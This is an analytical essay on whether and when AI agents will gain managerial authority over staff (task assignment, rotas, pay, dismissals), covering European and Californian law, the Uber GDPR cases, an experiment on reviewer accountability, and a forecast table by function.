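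An agent can be on the organization chart without managing anyone. Wiles and colleagues describe an agent in a finance department that matches invoices to orders, sends them to the right person and asks for missing documents on its own, but can't release a payment until a manager signs off. A firm could divide authority over staff in the same way, by letting an agent swap two people's shifts but not dismiss them.

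A fall in the number of managers would be weak evidence that agents were taking over their authority. A firm with 1,000 workers needs 100 first-line managers if each supervises ten people, and 67 if each supervises 15. Software that writes rotas and checks calls could make the larger teams workable, but a firm could also enlarge teams to save money and leave 67 people to do the work of 100. Managers in the OECD survey describe a changing job, with 60% reporting a greater need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and 32% a greater need for social skills, such as resolving conflicts. The survey reached only people who still had the job.

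### What agents change

Missing information best explains why software managed well in some workplaces and badly in others. AI agents can get more of that information because they can read a sick note or ask a worker why a job is late. They can also deal with requests that nobody planned for.

One agent can also perform several functions. Until now, a firm that wanted software to write rotas, score calls and answer leave requests usually had to buy and connect several products. In every country the OECD surveyed, high cost was the main reason managers gave for not using algorithmic management. An agent with access to the calendar, the call recordings and the staff inbox could lower that cost, especially for small firms.

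Combining functions in one agent also creates a problem. When the rota software and the call-scoring software are separate, call scores can't affect anyone's shifts unless someone connects the two. An agent that does both jobs might read that a worker is having trouble sleeping and take it into account days later when it assigns the early shift or scores a slow call. That could be kind or unfair, and the worker would have no easy way to find out which. Agreements that reserve call scores for coaching would also be much harder to enforce.

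Somebody still has to give AI agents authority. Decades ago, any firm could have written a ranking rule like the one behind Amazon's warnings. Most never did, so better AI will not by itself persuade them to let software discipline people.

### Reliability over long tasks

Agents have become much better at long tasks. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

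These results apply only partly to managing people. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, whereas a manager's job is ongoing and most of its important parts aren't covered by a brief. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, did not check its handbook when the employee was late, though it found the relevant rules as soon as someone told it to look. Neither the index nor METR's estimate measures whether an agent notices a problem that nobody has pointed out. Staff also learn which excuses work on a manager, while a freelance client has little reason to do that with an agent.

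Amazon's Eluna comes closer to managing, because it assigns tasks to warehouse workers. About 3% of its decisions to go ahead with a stock check were wrong. At that rate, an agent that managed a team of 20 and made 30 small decisions a day would make about one mistake a day.

Whether an agent's error rate is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a supervisor earns £30 an hour and an agent saves five minutes, or £2.50, on each decision. If 3% of the agent's decisions are wrong and the supervisor would have made no mistakes, the firm saves money as long as a mistake costs less than about £83 (£2.50 ÷ 0.03), and a badly chosen pick list costs far less than that.

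Now suppose that dismissing someone takes a supervisor ten hours of meetings and paperwork, worth £300, and that an agent could do all of it. With the same 3% error rate, the firm loses money if a wrongful dismissal costs more than £10,000 in legal fees, compensation and lost goodwill. If the supervisor also gets 2% of dismissals wrong, the agent adds one mistake per hundred and the limit rises to £30,000. If the agent were as accurate as the supervisor, it would save money whatever a wrongful dismissal cost. Nobody seems to have measured how often human managers dismiss the wrong person, so a firm can't yet tell which case it is in.

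Dismissals are also rare. A supervisor might assign hundreds of tasks a week but dismiss only a few people a year. Automating task assignment saves far more time, which would favour starting there even if the law treated both decisions alike.

### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It covers ordinary employers as well as platforms, and disputes are usually about what counts as human involvement.

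In a case brought by Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that decisions by Uber's software counted as solely automated, even though Uber argued that its staff had reviewed them. According to Fountain Court, the court found on the facts that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. The court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber then failed to hand over enough information, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*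 (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and had deactivated others, sometimes permanently, because of low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is the second-largest ever under the GDPR. A court may still reduce or cancel it, but until then any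 large European employer considering automatic dismissal has to allow for a penalty of that size.

Enforcement was also slow. Drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020, and the fine came six years later. A firm willing to take the risk could run an unlawful system for years before anyone stopped it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive has more specific rules for the roughly 43 million people there who work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss such a worker, and that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. For other significant decisions, workers get access to human review, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). If the law requires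 only a review, software can cut someone off on Friday night and the worker may have to wait until Monday for a person to look at the case, whereas a worker whose suspension requires a human decision can keep working until someone makes it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.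 Delay will probably weaken the rules in much of Europe for a year or two, but Article 22 applies in the meantime.

The directive also doesn't cover supermarkets or call centres with ordinary employees. The OECD notes that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, which could extend similar rules to these workplaces.

### California and the other American states

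California has passed a law that its sponsor's office describes as the first of this kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, partly because of its notification rules, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*.

Under the new law, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, they must have a person review the decision, notify the worker and provide access to data, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) adds that the reviewer must verify the decision with information from outside the system.

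This last requirement could be demanding. At Andon Market, Luna has access to the clock-in times, the messages and the security cameras. If an agent can read every record a firm keeps, a reviewer who wants outside information has to talk to people, such as the employee and others on the shift. A careful manager would do this anyway, but it takes most of the time the firm hoped to save.

SB 947 may remove some authority that software already has. If Amazon's automatic write-ups for slow work count as discipline, the company will need a person to check each one at its Californian warehouses from July 2027. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that another law Newsom signed at the same time bans employers from using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. That would rule out the emotion scoring that some call centres have tried.

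Merchant describes these laws as some of the only AI protections for workers in the country. Annette Bernhardt, who directs a programme on technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that there were "literally no rules of the road" for algorithmic management. In most other states, an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or retaliatory, even if software makes the decision. So an American employer outside California that let an agent dismiss staff would face few legal barriers specific to AI. If such dismissals stay rare there too, the law can't be the main reason.

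### Who answers for a mistake

An AI system can't pay damages or lose its job, so the employer answers for what it does. Responsibility inside the firm is less clear. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers were concerned about unclear accountability when a tool makes a wrong decision, making it their most common concern.

Wiles and colleagues tested whether the way a firm describes its AI affects who feels responsible. They gave managers 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors, which were job descriptions for managers in human resources and budgets for those in finance. They randomly told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

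Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no clear difference. It did matter among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. When the drafts came from an "AI employee" instead of a tool:

- Accuracy in finding errors fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, or 16%, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.
- The share who asked for an additional review, which could cost them money if they had already caught most of the errors, rose from 50% to about 72%.
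- Managers assigned 42% of the responsibility to themselves instead of 51%, and 27% to the AI instead of 19%.

The human employee's label didn't have these effects, so managers weren't simply relaxing because a subordinate had done the work.

The result needs replication. If the final sample had the same share of such organisations as the survey, only about 190 managers belonged to this group, or roughly 60 for each label. The organisations chose whether to list agents, so something else about them may explain the reaction, although the researchers found no similar pattern by firm size, industry or use of AI. Three of the four researchers work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, which advises firms on adopting AI, so they had no obvious reason to find a drawback to adoption.

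People in this experiment supervised an AI rather than being managed by one, but the European and Californian rules also expect a person to check what the software proposes. If a firm calls its agent a manager and reviewers then check it less carefully, their approval could become as symbolic as the reviews that the Amsterdam court rejected. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers dismissal recommendations with planted errors, attributing some to a tool and others to an "AI manager".

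Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, and real authority is effective control over it, which comes from having the information and the initiative. If an agent recommends 100 dismissals and a human reviewer spends two minutes on each and approves 99, the reviewer has the formal authority, but the agent has nearly all of the real authority. An agent could have that much real authority years before any law allows it to dismiss someone.

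### Whether workers will accept it

The OECD reports that managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain gave staff resistance as their second most common reason for not adopting algorithmic management. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills. Managers may exaggerate their staff's resistance or use it as a polite excuse for not buying the software.

Workers' own experience gives them some reason to object. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true figure is a third as high, few employers would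 tolerate that error rate from a human manager.

Objections slow a firm down only if workers can act on them. Platform drivers have mostly kept driving and taken their objections to court. Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that some began a European class action in September 2026 over Uber's pay-setting system, which they say broke privacy law and pushed down earnings. Skilled professionals can leave more easily, so a firm takes a bigger risk by putting an agent in charge of them.

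In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, about 57% of managers who saw the "AI tool" label said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with an AI agent on their organisation chart. The experiment didn't measure whether they would be comfortable working for one.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was already more bullish than most, so the conclusion supports Todd's own view, but the agents' results on freelance work are consistent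 with it.

Forecasts of AI agents' authority often come from people with something to sell. Microsoft advertises autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", and Amazon markets the next phase of AI in call centres as "intelligent teammates". Firms' own plans are another source. Wiles and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of organisations had adopted AI agents and another 44% planned to do so soon. But organisations can announce plans without carrying them out, and can adopt an agent without letting it decide anything about their staff.

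It is therefore sensible to expect agents to become capable sooner than most people think, but not to assume that firms will hand over authority as quickly. Forecasts should be earlier for functions where capability is the main obstacle, such as assigning legal cases, but faster progress changes much less where the obstacle is law or liability.

### A forecast for each function

The dates below are for American employers with at least 1,000 staff. Each range is the period when a tenth of the employers that have the relevant kind of job would first let an AI agent make decisions that take effect unless someone reverses them. Fixed rules and prediction models don't count as AI agents. Each percentage is the author's judgement of the chance that this happens by the end of the range's last year. In the row on proposing dismissals, the agent only makes recommendations.

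| Function and role | What the agent would decide | Dates | Chance (author's judgement) | Result that would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment in warehouses | Where to move people when something goes wrong | 2027–2028 | 80% | A field experiment in which an agent does no better than a fixed rule |
| Call coaching | Which calls to discuss and what to practise | 2027–2028 | 75% | A year-long trial in which more staff leave under an AI coach |
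| First interviews for entry-level jobs | Which applicants go no further | 2027–2029 | 70% | Signs that applicants with chatbots pass the interview and then leave sooner |
| Shop shifts | Rotas, swaps and leave | 2027–2029 | 65% | Repeated breaches of working-time law at chains that use agents |
| Professional casework | Who gets which case | 2029–2032 | 50% | A trial in which an agent beats team leaders (earlier) or loses to a simple rule (later) |
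| Pay of employees | Individual pay within a budget | 2030–2034 | 35% | The outcome of the class action against Uber |
| Proposing dismissals | When to open a case and what to recommend | 2027–2029 | 75% | Evidence that reviewers approve almost everything |
| Deciding dismissals | Who has to leave | 2032–2037 | 15% | Several states copying SB 947 (later), or agents proving more accurate than managers (earlier) |

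AI agents could gain authority over task assignment first because software already makes the final decisions about it in many warehouses, so the firm would only be replacing one program with another. Mistakes do little harm, and someone usually notices them within the hour. The main doubt is whether firms will bother, since a fixed rule that hands out pick lists costs almost nothing to run. An agent is only worth using when, for example, a conveyor jams or three people call in sick.

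An AI coach in a call centre needs very little authority, and feedback from an AI raised the debt collectors' results even when they knew its source. But that experiment lasted only a month, and call centres lose so many workers that a small rise in turnover could cancel the gain. Firms that add emotion scoring would also be subject to California's ban.

An employer that already uses an AI interviewer, as PSG does in the Philippines, will be tempted to let it reject the weakest applicants on its own. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't prevent this. This will probably happen several years later in Europe, because rejecting applicants without human involvement is likely to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

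An agent that talks to staff and must run each rota through ordinary scheduling software could handle shift swaps and leave requests without most of Luna's mistakes. It would also need a limit on how many people can be off at once.

Professional casework will take longer because trial results are slow to come out. Peru's agency ran its experiment in 2023, and the results came out in 2026. If a similar agency began a trial of an AI agent in 2027, other employers might not see the results until about 2030. Some employers won't wait, and law firms or consultancies with good records of past work could start earlier.

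Uber's software already sets drivers' pay, but employees' pay is harder to automate. Employees compare their pay with colleagues', and equal-pay law requires employers to explain any gap between men and women. Most employers also review pay once a year, so an agent would save little time.

Having an agent open disciplinary cases and draft recommendations would be a modest step from what Luna and Amazon's software already do. Firms will like this because an agent applies rules evenly and keeps good records. Letting the agent decide would add little to those benefits and would leave the firm without a manager who could explain the decision in court. The final row's figure is therefore low, even though most states would allow an agent to decide.

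### What could make change faster or slower

The strongest reason to expect faster change is that firms don't have to announce it. A company can require a person to sign every decision and give that person 200 cases a day, too many to review carefully. Under the test of what happens when nobody intervenes, the agent would have no managerial authority, because no decision takes effect without a signature. In practice, the agent would be making the decisions. In that practical sense, agents could control many dismissals at large firms by 2030. Regulators could ask firms what share of the agent's recommendations reviewers reverse. A low share would suggest that the agent is in control, though it could also mean that its recommendations are good. Planting a few wrong recommendations, as Wiles and colleagues planted errors in their documents, would show whether reviewers catch mistakes.

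Small firms may also move sooner than the table implies. A café owner who spends Sunday night writing the rota has no human resources department to object and would be glad to hand the task to an agent.

Many firms have not adopted even simple management software. Software that counts late arrivals takes a few lines of code and needs no AI, yet 60% of the Japanese managers in the OECD survey worked at firms with no algorithmic management tool. Across the six countries, only 14% of managers had a tool that sanctions poor performance. The technology was available, so something else held those firms back. If firms are similarly reluctant to use agents, most of the dates in the table are too early, except perhaps those for task assignment.

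A single bad case could also slow the transfer of authority to agents. If an agent dismissed dozens of people because of a faulty clock, the case would be easy to bring to court and easy to report, and other employers would probably respond by requiring more human sign-offs. Uber's fine may already have had some of that effect in Europe.

Field experiments would narrow these ranges more than better models would. None of the studies so far has put an AI agent in charge of a team and compared it with a human manager over a year. A retail chain with 60 shops could randomly give 30 of them an agent that handles rotas, leave and lateness, keep human managers in the rest, and track sales, staff turnover and complaints. If staff turnover after 12 months were no higher in the agent-run shops than in the others, the forecast dates for agents running shop shifts should move a year or more earlier.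 If it were ten percentage points higher, most chains would have good reason to wait.
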